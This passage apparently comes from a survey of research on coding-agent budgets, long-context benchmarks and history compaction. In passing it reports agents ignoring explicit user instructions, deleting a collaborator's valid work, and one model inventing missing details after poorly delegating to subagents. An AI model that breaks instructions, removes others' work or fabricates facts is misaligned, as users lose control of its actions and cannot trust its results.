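| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 216 | 0.7% |

GLM-5.3-Flash succeeded as often as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 73 fewer calls. The model that made the most calls succeeded once in 150 runs.

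DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made about as many calls for business operations as the reference solutions did, 27 against 29. Its extra calls were lookups. It made 111 database queries against 59, and 43 document searches and reads against 11.5. On average, 16 of its database reads exactly repeated an earlier one and returned the same result. Some of these may have been sensible checks, but failed runs contained more of them than successful runs did. More than half of Qwen3.5-9B's calls returned errors, mostly after it requested data it had no permission to see.

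Better information helped more than additional lookups. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate rose from 43.3% to 70.0% when Zhao and colleagues gave it all the customer's facts at the start, and to 50.0% when they gave it the right documents.

The number of steps an agent needs also depends on the model. *OfficeTown* (Wei, Ying and colleagues, 2026) scored models on 406 simulated office tasks at limits between 8 and 48 steps. GPT-6 Astra reached 40 out of 100 within 16 steps, Claude Opus 5.5 within 18 and DeepSeek V4-Flash within 24, while the older Kimi-K2.5 needed 42. Of these four, only Kimi-K2.5 would have missed that score under a 25-step cap. Office tasks differ from coding, but the same probably applies to coding agents, so a cap that suits one model may be too low for a weaker one.

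### Whether an agent can keep count

Announcing the budget didn't help, and Nabi and colleagues suggest this is because a model can't easily track how many tokens it has used. It can count its steps, since each one is visible in its history, so telling an agent about a step cap might work better.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to inspect a coding task and predict how many tokens they would need. The highest correlation between predicted and actual use was 0.39, and every model tended to underestimate. For two older Claude models, making the prediction cost more than twice as much as doing the task.

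*Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports the second half with a remark in its description of the set-up. The researchers gave an agent chains of five programming requests, allowed it 120 commands per request, and added a line to each result showing how many it had used. They say that without this counter, agents tended to use all their commands exploring and submit nothing. The paper gives no figures for this and had no placebo, so the remark is weaker evidence than the trial's null result.

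The two findings are also compatible because the agents faced different choices. The model in the placebo trial submitted a complete program at every attempt, so it had no exploration to cut short or unsaved work to lose, and could do little with the information. Ma and colleagues' agent had to decide when to stop reading and start writing, and it scored zero if it left no file. This difference could matter more than whether the harness counts steps or tokens.

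*Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) directly tested a tool-call counter, but on agents that searched the web. Without a counter, these agents tended to stop too early. Raising the cap for Gemini 2.5 Pro from 10 to 100 calls per tool increased its average number of searches only from 8 to 14, and its accuracy only from 10.3% to 12.6%. When agents were shown their used and remaining calls after every result, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 2.6 points in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. But the counter came with advice on how to use the allotted calls, and there was no placebo. In the placebo trial, an unrelated sentence produced a larger gain than any of these.

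Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, give a reason to doubt that a counter is enough. They told two small Qwen3.5 models their total and remaining budget at every step as the models wrote Python code to complete requests in a set of simulated apps. With a budget of 36 steps, the larger model completed 37% of tasks within budget and the smaller completed 19%. All the models in the experiment had this information, so the results don't show whether the counter helped a little or not at all.

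Agents may be able to use a step budget better than a token budget, but none of these experiments establishes that. Showing it would require a trial of both kinds of cap on the same tasks, with a counter in some runs and a placebo in others.

### Training agents to respect a budget

Lamb and colleagues at Apple and the University of Oxford then used reinforcement learning to train the models to use the information. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Ordinary training rewards only success, but the researchers also made the reward depend on whether the agent kept within a stated budget, which varied from task to task. They trained separate agents for budgets of steps, tool calls and tokens.

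Agents trained only to succeed often went over budget, even though they received the same information. The better budget rewards made agents more likely to finish within the limit and to succeed within it. The agents generally used more steps or tokens when the budget was larger or the task was harder. With step budgets, they also did this on another benchmark without further training.

Agents with step budgets learned to request more than one tool call in a step. With 10 steps, three of the trained agents made about 1.9 calls per step, compared with 1.5 or 1.6 when they had 32 steps. An agent trained only to succeed made about one call per step. Training can therefore help an agent do more work within a step cap.

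Results depended on the exact reward used in training. A simple rule that gave no reward for any run over budget came within 3.3 points of the best method's success at each budget, on average. Stopping training runs at the limit instead widened the gap to 7.6 points, probably because the model couldn't learn from what happened after it exceeded the limit. A third rule penalised every run that went over budget, even a successful one. It generally produced the best compliance but left a gap of 6.0 points in success, perhaps because the agents became too cautious near the limit.

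Compliance also has a drawback, because agents that spent more generally solved more tasks when the researchers removed the cut-off and counted every success. The models were small, with four and nine billion parameters, so the size of these effects in leading models is uncertain.

### Why expensive runs often fail

Outside such experiments, failed runs usually use more tokens than successful ones. In *SWE-Effi*, Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues (2025) tested five harnesses, each with three models, on 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports and feature requests from GitHub. Failed runs used more tokens on average in 14 of the 15 pairings.

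The largest gap between failed and successful runs came from SWE-agent, an early coding agent, using OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Its failed runs averaged 8.9 million tokens and 192 model requests, while its successful runs averaged 1.9 million tokens and 82 requests. The researchers had capped spending at $1 per problem, but the model was so cheap that the agent could take many unproductive steps before reaching the cap. The averages for successful runs come from only five solved problems.

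Agentless, however, is a harness that follows a fixed procedure, and with the same model it made about 82 requests when it failed and 84 when it succeeded. Failed runs that use many requests seem to be a particular risk when the model itself decides whether to continue. Fan and colleagues argue that agents lack a way to recognise that further work is futile.

Difficulty explains some of the difference, since hard problems make runs longer and more likely to fail. Bai and colleagues removed most of this effect by running each model four times on each of the benchmark's 500 problems and ranking the four runs by cost. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. On average, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and the more expensive runs contained more repeated views and edits of the same files.

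Models also differed in how many extra tokens they used on problems that none of them solved. There were 230 problems that all eight models solved and 100 that no model solved. GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens on the unsolved problems than on those that every model solved, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more.

*SWE-Marathon* (2026) found a similar pattern in much larger jobs. Within each task, the fifth of runs that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time, compared with 8.3% for the fifth that used the most. Obvious waste, such as rereading a file or making an edit that changed nothing, made up only 6% to 18% of tool calls, so most of the unproductive work in a long run is harder to detect. *BeyondSWE* (2026) also reports that success rises with token use at first, then flattens or falls.

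These comparisons show that a long run is a warning sign, but they don't show that a lower cap would have helped the expensive runs. An agent often continues because something has gone wrong, and stopping it sooner saves money without fixing the problem. Measuring the effect of a cap requires experiments that vary it.

### When a higher cap helps

Nabi and colleagues recount that in 2024 SWE-agent's developers suspected a larger budget would add little to their agent's performance. The developers gave each problem a spending limit, and when it ran out the harness submitted whatever edits the agent had made, so a run could still pass if the agent had already written the fix. Their suspicion fits an agent that either finds a solution early or keeps repeating itself. The gains in the placebo trial don't refute it, because the caps in that trial were so tight that many runs allowed only one attempt.

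*SWE-Shift* (2026) covers more of the range, giving five coding agents budgets from 0.5 to 16 million tokens with the same tasks, tools and scoring. Up to four million tokens, each doubling raised the success rate by 0.8 to 2.7 percentage points. Going from four million to 16 million added less than 0.3 points, and the success rate with the largest budget was still only 7% to 12%. The code changed while the agents were working, and more tokens don't help an agent that never checks whether its information is still correct. Some agents relied on outdated information or removed a collaborator's valid work.

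The gains last longer when tests reveal failures and the agent can start again. In *FC-SWE* (2026), a model needed five attempts per problem to solve at least half of 500 problems, using an average of 8.2 million tokens per problem. Solving 60% took ten attempts and 13.6 million tokens. After reinforcement learning designed around failed attempts, the model reached the same levels with two attempts and 3.2 million tokens, and four attempts and 5.1 million tokens. The count stops at the first success, so a user would need tests good enough to recognise one.

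An agent that reaches its cap may still have failed with a higher one. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), a report on a joint agent-testing exercise, describes a model whose failures on a set of cybersecurity problems came when it ran out of tokens. Simulating much larger budgets barely improved its success rate.

The agent's last calls before the stop better indicate whether a higher cap would help. It is likely to help if the agent was still passing more tests, finding relevant files or working through a list of necessary changes. The extra budget will probably be wasted if the agent was repeatedly reopening the same files, undoing its own edits or getting the same error. However, an agent may also reopen a file because the harness removed the first result from its history. A developer can test whether a higher cap helps by resuming a sample of stopped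 runs with a larger budget and counting how many succeed.

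## Tests of how well models use a long context window

An agent with a higher tool-call limit accumulates a longer history, and the extra calls help little if the model can no longer use what it read earlier. A model may accept a million tokens and answer a question about any single sentence in them, but fail to combine twenty of those sentences. To measure context degradation, researchers ask a model the same kind of question at several context lengths and record how far its accuracy falls.

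Coding agents need several skills to use a long context, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. An agent may have to recall an error message from 150 calls ago, tell the current version of a file from three older versions still in its history, or trace which functions depend on the one it is about to change.

### How the tests work

The simplest test is the needle in a haystack, which Greg Kamradt published in 2023. The tester inserts one unrelated sentence at a chosen depth in a long filler text and asks the model a question that only this sentence answers. The tester then repeats this at other depths and with more filler. An out-of-place sentence is easy to spot, so a perfect score shows little more than the model's ability to retrieve text from every part of its window.

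OpenAI's MRCR test is harder because the wrong answers look like the right one. The prompt is a long artificial conversation in which a user asks for many short pieces of writing. In the eight-needle version, the user makes the same request eight times, such as for a poem about a certain animal, and gets a different poem each time. The model then has to reproduce a specific one, such as the third. A program scores how closely the answer matches the original, so a result of 76% is the average similarity, not the share of correct answers. A coding agent has a similar problem when its history contains several versions of the same file from successive edits.

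GraphWalks tests whether a model can follow links. The prompt lists connections between points with meaningless names. Some questions ask for the points that lie a given number of links from a starting point (a breadth-first search, or BFS). Others ask only which points link directly to a given one (its parents). A BFS question can't be answered from a single passage, because each link the model finds determines which links it has to look for next. An agent does similar work when it looks for everything that a change to one function could break. The score is

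F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the listed points that are correct and R is the share of the correct points that the model listed. A model that lists eight of ten correct points and no wrong ones scores 0.89.

A model's score depends heavily on the test. The vendor blog CodingFleet collected scores for Claude Opus 4.7 at a million tokens. The model got 89% with one needle, 56% with eight needles, and 32.2% on eight-needle MRCR.

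### Early findings

In January 2025 Paul Gauthier, who develops the coding tool Aider, wrote that every model seemed to get confused beyond about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens. Models stopped obeying their system prompts and could not find or copy code correctly. He had seen this with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek, and thought it was perhaps the biggest problem Aider's users had. The example agent in the earlier cost calculations would reach that range by its fifth call. Gauthier was writing from experience and gave no error rates.

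RULER, a set of tests from 2024, went beyond single facts by including questions that require a model to combine facts scattered through the text. In July 2025, the company Chroma published a report on context rot. According to the garrit.xyz blog post *Don't trust large context windows*, this research shows that only a fraction of the advertised window is usable and that performance declines gradually as the window fills.

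A gradual decline is easy to miss if the test prompts are too short. *Long Context Benchmarks*, a survey from March 2026, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 looked almost perfect on needle tests, scoring 98.2% on prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens. GPT-5.2's results ended at 256,000 tokens, and the decline beyond that length became visible only with GPT-5.4, which had a window of a million tokens.

### Scores at up to a million tokens

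By the time of that survey, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered million-token windows, but their models' scores on eight-needle MRCR varied widely. The table adds later models and the figures from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro*.

| Model | Score on shorter prompts | Score near a million tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% (128,000, average) | 26.3% (at a million) | Google DeepMind |
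| GPT-5.4 | – | 36.6% (512,000 to a million) | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% (at a million) | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 32.2% (at a million) | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% (at a million) | CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000 to 512,000) | 73.8% (512,000 to a million) | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000 to 512,000) | 96.3% (512,000 to a million) | OpenAI |

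Google's last figure is for prompts of a million tokens, while OpenAI's covers a range that starts at about half that length and so includes easier prompts. This difference in length can't explain the largest gaps, such as the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra, both of which OpenAI measured over the same range.

Newer models have not always done better. Opus 4.7 scored less than half as high as Opus 4.6, so a developer who upgrades for better coding may lose some recall over long histories. The clearest advance is GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which fell 3.7 points short of a perfect score on the longest prompts, compared with 26.2 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison commented that OpenAI may have solved one of the persistent problems in long-context processing.

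Following links remains harder than finding passages. Agentpedia reports GraphWalks results from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, a more restricted version of Fable 5. On BFS questions, Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million, while Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On the simpler questions about parents, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 at a million tokens. Mythos 5's results are averages of five trials at maximum reasoning effort, according to the wiki jc-aiwiki. Scores haveAlso risen quickly. On the million-token BFS questions, CodingFleet lists about 40 for Opus 4.6 and 45.4 for GPT-5.5.

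The leading models of the autumn are hard to compare. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra include no MRCR scores for Claude. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 uses a single long-context test, in which the model rebuilds software. Anthropic's November benchmark table for Fable 5.2 includes no long-context test.

The best model shows little of the older problem with finding a passage and telling it apart from similar ones. Mythos 5 still lost about 12 points on multi-step links when the text grew from 256,000 tokens to a million. All of these tests give the model the whole text at once with a precise question about it, whereas a coding agent has to decide for itself what to read and notice when an earlier result matters.

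### When the agent has to find the text itself

In *LOCA-bench*, Zeng, Huang and He (2026) kept an agent's instructions the same while enlarging its environment. In one task, the agent collects the dates of final exams from a course website and from emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. They made this task longer by adding courses, announcements and irrelevant messages. They measured its size by using scripted tool calls to fetch everything the agent would need to read, then counting the tokens.

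One test used 15 adapted tasks. Five versions of each task were generated at each of seven sizes, so each model had 75 runs per size. A run succeeded only if the agent left the files and databases in the correct final state.

| Model | Context window | 8,000 tokens | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0% | 65.3% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400,000 | 72.0% | 52.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
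| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0% | 36.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 130,000 | 78.7% | 45.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |

The steepest falls happened partly because the context windows were too small. When a history outgrew the window, the harness dropped the oldest text, and the agent had to fetch it again. Opus 4.5 had this problem well before the last column, because its runs at 128,000 tokens averaged 433,000 tokens in total.

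Gemini 3 Flash gives clearer evidence. When the task required reading 128,000 tokens, its runs averaged 101,000 tokens, about a tenth of its context window, yet it succeeded only a third as often as at 8,000 tokens. Because the average run took in less text than the task required, the agent probably missed some of the information it needed in many runs, which may explain the lower success rate.

The researchers found in the logs that most models made more tool calls as the environment grew to 96,000 tokens, but the number levelled off after that. In one run, the agent had to find all the products in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found none that qualified, and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. Better recall would not have helped, because the agent had not fetched the other products.

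Other runs failed after the agent had found the right information. One agent correctly read a machine's vibration as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46. A fuller context window accounts for only part of the decline, because larger environments can also involve more work. For example, a longer list of courses gives the agent more exams to enter.

These models date from 2025 and the tasks are office and data work, so we can't assume that GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.2 would decline by the same amount in a codebase. But the decline is a reason not to treat a high MRCR score as proof that an agent will work well with a nearly full window.

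### Tests on large codebases

*LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict this, because it reports that agents cope remarkably well with long contexts. It tested agents on 8,000 scenarios in 1,000 software projects and ten programming languages. The scenarios include finding bugs, adding features, restructuring code across files and checking security. The agent gets eight tools for reading, searching and editing files, and may take up to 50 turns. Nine metrics score how well it understood the project and how efficiently it worked.

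The researchers describe the range of the test as 10,000 to a million tokens, but this is the size of the project, not of the text in the model's window. In 90% of evaluations, the agent starts with only the README file, the names and locations of the project's files, and the names of the files where the program begins, and has to search for the rest. The harness starts to shorten files the agent hasn't used recently when the window is 40% full, and summarises older turns at 60%. Loading a whole project at the start was practical only below 100,000 tokens. The good results therefore show that agents can search a larger project without a large loss of performance, but they are little evidence of how well a model works with 900,000 tokens in its window.

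Even the project sizes are doubtful. The largest has 41,000 lines of code and the median has 5,800. Salesforce's summary of the work, *Beyond 100K Tokens*, equates a million tokens with about 300,000 lines, which would make the largest project about 137,000 tokens. Anthropic estimates that a million tokens hold at least 75,000 lines, which would make it at most about 550,000 tokens. The projects are also artificial. They come from an earlier benchmark, *LoCoBench*, for which Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated the code automatically from written specifications. Real codebases accumulate inconsistencies and outdated comments over years, which could make them harder to search.

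Successful agents first used semantic search to find relevant modules and then read selected files, while others tried to read everything. Salesforce reports that the selective agents understood the code about as well as the others and were 5% to 6% more efficient. Some models with 128,000-token context windows did better than models with million-token windows. Runs averaged 10 to 22 turns, far below the limit of 50.

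Qiu and colleagues also found that agents with higher comprehension scores tended to have lower efficiency scores, which they call a fundamental trade-off. The correlation, −0.42, accounts for only about 18% of the variation. Some of the correlation may come from the scoring, since an agent that reads more files uses more calls almost by definition. None of the eight tools runs commands or tests, so the agents lacked the feedback that real coding agents use to correct mistakes.

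ProgramBench, the test in Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1, comes closer to a long coding run. The agent receives a compiled program and its documentation, and must write source code for a new program that behaves the same way. It can't use the internet or tools that recover the original code. The 200 programs range from small utilities to large systems such as the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg. More than 247,000 automated tests check the results.

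Anthropic left out 34 programs because the original versions failed more than a tenth of their tests, which suggested that the tests were unreliable. On the other 166, Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the tests, Fable 5 passed 86.3% and Opus 5 passed 85.4%. These percentages don't show how many programs the models rebuilt completely.

Some of Fable 5.1's runs used the full million-token window, so the model can clearly do useful work in very long runs. But Anthropic doesn't break the scores down by run length. Runs that filled the window may have passed far fewer tests than short ones, and if so, the cause could be either the full window or a harder program. Separating the two would require giving an agent the same coding job with different amounts of earlier text in its window.

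### Instructions that are still in the window

A user might tell an agent at the start of a run not to change the public interface, then find 200 tool calls later that the agent has changed it. If the harness has compacted the history, the instruction may be gone, but agents also break instructions that are still in the context window.

Zeng and colleagues observed agents ignoring instructions more often as the context grew. In one run, an agent was told to add results to an existing file in the same format, without changing the column names. It never opened the file and wrote its results under different names. The researchers give examples but don't report how often agents ignored instructions at each context length.

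The developers' evidence also doesn't show how often models follow early instructions in long runs. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models sometimes took a message sent during a run as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints, and says GPT-6 Astra does this less. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1, which shares its weights with Fable 5.1, less likely than earlier Claude models to ignore explicit constraints.

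A useful measurement would have to count the opportunities to break a rule as well as the violations. Suppose an agent has a constant 0.5% chance of breaking a certain rule each time it edits a file. It will break the rule at least once in 10% of runs with 20 edits and in 63% of runs with 200. Users would conclude that the agent forgets its instructions over time, although late edits were no more likely to break the rule than early ones. To detect real forgetting, researchers would need to compare the rate of violations per edit early and late in the run, and then repeat the instruction shortly before some of the late edits to see whether the rate falls.

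In either case, an agent is more likely to break a rule at least once during a long run. For important rules, having the harness enforce them, for example by refusing edits to a protected folder, is safer than relying on a sentence at the top of the history.

### A full history or a short selection

Developers disagree about what to do with a large window. Some prefer to let the agent keep everything, so that the requirements, code and failed attempts all stay available and nobody has to predict which will matter. After compaction, an agent often has to reread its files because the summary lacks detail, which can soon refill a small window. OpenAI notes that a summary can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves, details that stop an agent from trying the same fix twice.

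Others keep the context short however large the window is. The site garrit.xyz assumes that a model becomes unreliable at around 100,000 tokens and calls everything beyond that a "dumb zone". On this view, automatic compaction comes too late because the agent has already worked in that zone and the weakened model then writes the summary. The site instead describes starting a new session with a manually written specification, which also saves the cost of re-reading old text.

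The retrieval scores support keeping the history, at least with the newest models. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect MRCR score between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a general limit of 100,000. The limit was more realistic for the models of late 2025, since Opus 4.5's success rate in LOCA-bench fell from 84.0% at 32,000 tokens to 45.3% at 96,000.

Keeping failed attempts in the context window may lead a model to repeat the mistakes in them, although reasoning models did not do so in the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues.

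The best evidence for selection comes from a different part of LOCA-bench. Zeng and colleagues let agents write short programs that call the tools, process the results and return only the final answer, so most of the raw output never entered the window. At 128,000 tokens, this raised the success rates of all four models tested. GPT-5.2 rose from 38.7% to 49.3%, and its runs became 28% shorter. Opus 4.5 rose from 34.0% to 40.0% with the researchers' version of the method and to 49.3% with Anthropic's. Shorter context probably explains only part of the gain, because a program that loops through every page of results also won't stop after the first 100 products.

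Selection can also fail if the agent chooses badly. When the researchers ran Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's agent framework, which can divide work among subagents, its success rate was 26.7%, compared with 34.0% without it. With 75 runs in each condition, the difference could be due to chance, but in the logs, the model started many subagents without giving them the tools they needed and later made up some of the missing details. In Anthropic's more recent tests on ProgramBench, a lead agent that could start subagents got a higher final score than a single agent. Newer models may be better at dividing work, although the subagents could also use more tokens in total.

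The choice depends on whether anyone can tell in advance what the agent will need. A new session with a written specification suits a job with settled requirements, such as adding a field to a form. It is riskier when the agent is tracing an intermittent fault, because the clue may be an odd log line from an hour earlier that nobody would have thought to include in the specification. In both cases, bulky output that the agent can easily fetch again, such as a long directory listing, is worth keeping out of the window.

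## Experiments on shortening an agent's history

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that once the harness has compacted a run's history, the model receives only the shortened version. The model can't use anything the harness removed unless the agent finds it again. Finding it again takes tool calls, which are limited in a capped run.

### Five ways to shorten a history

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix invoices that come out a cent too high, and tells it not to change the database. The agent reads billing.py and finds that line 212 rounds the tax. It changes the rounding, but a refund test fails because refunds follow a different rule. By the time the agent has undone the change and opened refunds.py to look up that rule, its context window is full.

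| Method | What the model still has | What it no longer has |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise the history | A short account: line 212 rounds the tax, the first fix broke refunds, the refund rule is in refunds.py | The code itself, and perhaps the ban on changing the database |
| Drop the oldest messages | The undone edit and the text of refunds.py | The request, the ban and the location of the fault |
| Clear old tool results | The request, the ban and a record of each call | The text of billing.py and the output of the failed test |
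| Keep notes in a file | Whatever the agent wrote down, once it opens the file | Everything it didn't write down |
| Use a subagent | The subagent's report on how the two files round amounts | The code, and any detail missing from the report |

Most coding agents shorten their history by summarising it. According to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), the harness usually waits until the context window is 90% to 95% full, prompts the model to summarise its work, and starts a fresh window with that summary.

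Clearing old tool results is cheaper because the model doesn't have to write anything. In the version that Salle and colleagues tested, the harness keeps the latest 40,000 tokens of tool output and replaces older results with a placeholder. The names and arguments of the calls stay, so the history still shows that the model read billing.py. But each clearing breaks the match for prompt caching, so it makes sense to clear a lot at once. This version clears results only when it can free at least 20,000 tokens.

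Notes don't free any space by themselves, so an agent has to combine them with a summary or a new session. The harness can also save the complete history to disk. *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) describes a tool that lets the agent search that history for a word or text pattern after the first compaction. Each search counts against the agent's interaction budget, and the agent has to guess which words to look for. In the invoice example, a search for "refund" would bring back the failed test, but the agent would search for a ban on database changes only if it suspected one existed.

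A main agent that hands work to a subagent has to pass on the ban, because the subagent starts with an empty history.

### Liu's planning experiment

*What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (Liu, 2026) counts the extra calls agents make after losing part of their history. In the experiment, an agent manages a simulated project with ten tasks and a few shared resources. Some tasks have to follow others, some need a resource that is still in use, and some fail a set number of times before they succeed. The agent discovers many of these rules only when a task fails. It has three tools for looking up information and one for carrying out a task, and it can take at most 24 steps.

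Before every step, the harness kept the most recent part of the history, up to a fifth of the full length, and dropped the rest. Everything else stayed the same. Liu ran each model on ten versions of the project, and also tested DeepSeek with a tenth of the history.

| Model | History kept | Tasks completed, full history | Tasks completed, short history | Extra look-up calls per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
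| GPT-5.5 | A fifth | 80% | 85% | 42.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | A fifth | 83% | 72% | 32.9 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | A tenth | 83% | 66% | 41.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | A fifth | 75% | 66% | 2.9 |

GPT-5.5 completed about as many tasks as before, but its look-up calls tripled, from 21.0 to 63.9. Anyone measuring only completed tasks would have concluded that the cut did no harm. With so few runs, none of the changes in completion at a fifth of the history is statistically significant, but the increase in look-ups is clear for both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek. At a tenth of the history, DeepSeek's fall in completion is also significant. Its look-up calls rose from 22.2 to 63.2, and its calls to carry out tasks fell from 17.3 to 13.9.

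Liu then put the missing facts back in a message at the end of DeepSeek's shortened history. Restoring facts that the agent could have looked up, such as which tasks depend on which, cut its total calls from 72.9 to 35.8. The agent had made 38.8 calls with its full history, so this eliminated the whole increase. Completion rose from 66% to 80%. Restoring what the agent could only have learned from experience, such as why a task had failed, raised completion to 78% but saved only four calls.

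These figures may overstate how much harm forgetting does. When Liu added the lessons from experience to a full history, calls also fell, from 38.8 to 32.1, so having the lessons in a tidy list apparently helps even when the agent still has its whole history.

A summary that kept the facts avoided nearly all the extra calls. It took up no more room than the shortened history, yet DeepSeek completed 83% of tasks with 39.0 calls. However, a fixed program wrote this summary by extracting the observed facts and discarding the model's reasoning, whereas in ordinary compaction a model has to predict which details will matter.

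The accuracy of the listed facts mattered more than careful selection. Randomly chosen facts saved as many look-ups as facts chosen with hindsight. But when Liu replaced the facts that the agent could look up with invented ones about nonexistent tasks and resources, look-ups rose from 20.4 to 31.9 per run, which was more than with no list.

The effect did not appear in ALFWorld, a text game in which the agent does household jobs such as heating or cleaning an object. Across 90 pairs of runs, agents with a short history looked around no more often than agents with a full one. Liu concludes that the effect depends on what information the agent loses and how it can recover it. The ALFWorld result is weak evidence, because the agents completed only 10.0% of tasks with a full history and 8.9% with a short one. Agents that fail this often may rarely get far enough in a task to need the lost information.

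Neither setting involves real software work. A coding agent's finished edits stay on disk, and it may recover as much information by reopening one file as it would from dozens of look-ups in the planning game.

### How forgetting uses up the call limit

In the planning game, the cap of 24 steps already ended seven of DeepSeek's ten full-history runs, and it ended eight or nine of ten with a short history. The agent made up for the shorter history partly by requesting more calls in each step, about 3.3 with a tenth of the history compared with 1.7 with all of it. A cap on tool calls would have prevented this. GPT-5.5 averaged 39 calls per run with its full history and 82 with a fifth of it, so a cap of 40 calls would have allowed an average full-history run but stopped an average short-history run about halfway.

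Window size therefore affects how much work an agent can do within a given number of calls. The example agent from the earlier cost calculations fills a 200,000-token window at call 93 and, if compaction cuts its history to 15,000 tokens, again at about call 185. If it needed 20 calls to recover its place after each compaction, it would use 40 of its 200 calls on recovery. With a million-token window, it would reach the 200-call limit without compacting. The 20 calls are an assumption, but the same reasoning applies to any number. If a developer raises the call limit but keeps the window small, the agent will use some of the extra calls to reread material.

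Agents also take more steps after compaction in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for tasks such as payments and music. *ACON* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4.1 took 16.1 steps per task with its full history, 24.0 when a model summarised the history and 28.5 when the harness dropped old steps. *Adapting Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents with Counterfactual Continuations* (2026) reports extra steps for two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and MiniMax-M3. Compaction seldom made a task impossible for these two models, but more often made them succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

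### When a shorter history gives better results

Old information does harm in some tasks. *Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 on splitting hotel bills into separate items in Microsoft's accounting software. A run succeeded only if the items added up to the exact total. After each action, the software returned a snapshot of the whole form, making all earlier snapshots out of date.

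| History | Bills completed | Tokens for 50 bills | Failures from outdated information | Failures from stopping too early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 34 | 9 |
| Last five calls | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 6 | 18 |
| Last five calls and a short summary | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 4 | 3 |

The failures in 250 runs of each kind explain the result. With the complete history, the agent often acted on an old version of the form. With only five calls, it rarely did this, but it lost track of how much of the bill remained and stopped too soon. The summary let it keep track of the remaining amount again and used about 3% more tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained less from the summary, rising from 92.0% with five calls to 94.5%.

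Dropping old calls helped here and hurt in Liu's game because the game relies more on information from earlier steps. The newest snapshot of an expense form contains nearly everything the agent needs for its next action. In the planning game, a dependency discovered at step 3 still holds at step 20. A coding agent faces both situations, since an edit makes the earlier text of a file obsolete but the reason a fix failed stays true.

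Kang and colleagues showed that the instructions for writing a summary can make a large difference. They collected AppWorld tasks that the agent completed with its full history but failed with a summary. A second model compared the full and summarised histories, identified what the summary had left out, and rewrote the summarising instructions. GPT-4.1's success rate was 56.0% with its full history, 43.5% with a general instruction to summarise, and 56.5% with the best rewritten instructions.

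The results behind that average differed between short and long tasks. The rewritten instructions raised success on the easy tasks from 80.7% to 86.0%, but success on the hard ones stayed at 30.2%, compared with 39.7% for the full history. Even full histories peaked at about 10,000 tokens, so the experiment can't show whether the method would work on the much longer histories of coding agents.

*Control Under Compression* (Hou and Yang, 2026) reports much steeper losses from shortening the agent's fixed instructions, which explain the tools, the rules and the required format for requests. Its test, CompressAgent, leaves the history unchanged. Agents succeeded in 93.8% of runs with the full instructions and in up to 92.7% with three-quarters of them. At half length, the best shortening method gave a success rate of 67.9%, and at 35% of full length, the three better methods gave rates between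 19.9% and 47.0%.

These instructions averaged about 1,450 tokens. Some of the text was redundant, but the deeper cuts also removed details that the agent needed. An agent that has lost the required request format can't look it up, because every lookup must use that format. Four-fifths of the failures came from errors in using tools, and nearly all the rest came from requests that the harness couldn't parse.

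Models also perform poorly in experiments on recalling separate facts, since they have no tools to recover them. In *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026), Claude summarised 2,000 facts about drugs to about 1/37 of their original length. It then answered 8 of 20 questions correctly, and for the other 12 it answered that the information was gone.

*Lost in Compaction*, a preprint on LLM context compaction by the independent researcher Olivier, suggests that facts may be of little use even when they survive summarisation. In tests of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the models recalled at most 7% of facts from the summarised part of a conversation, although a keyword search of the summary found 82% to 93% of them. The search may overstate what the summary preserved, because a keyword can survive when the statement around it has become too vague to answer a question. Results on identical conversations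 differed by up to a factor of 14, so a single test of compaction is unreliable.

### Compaction in coding agents

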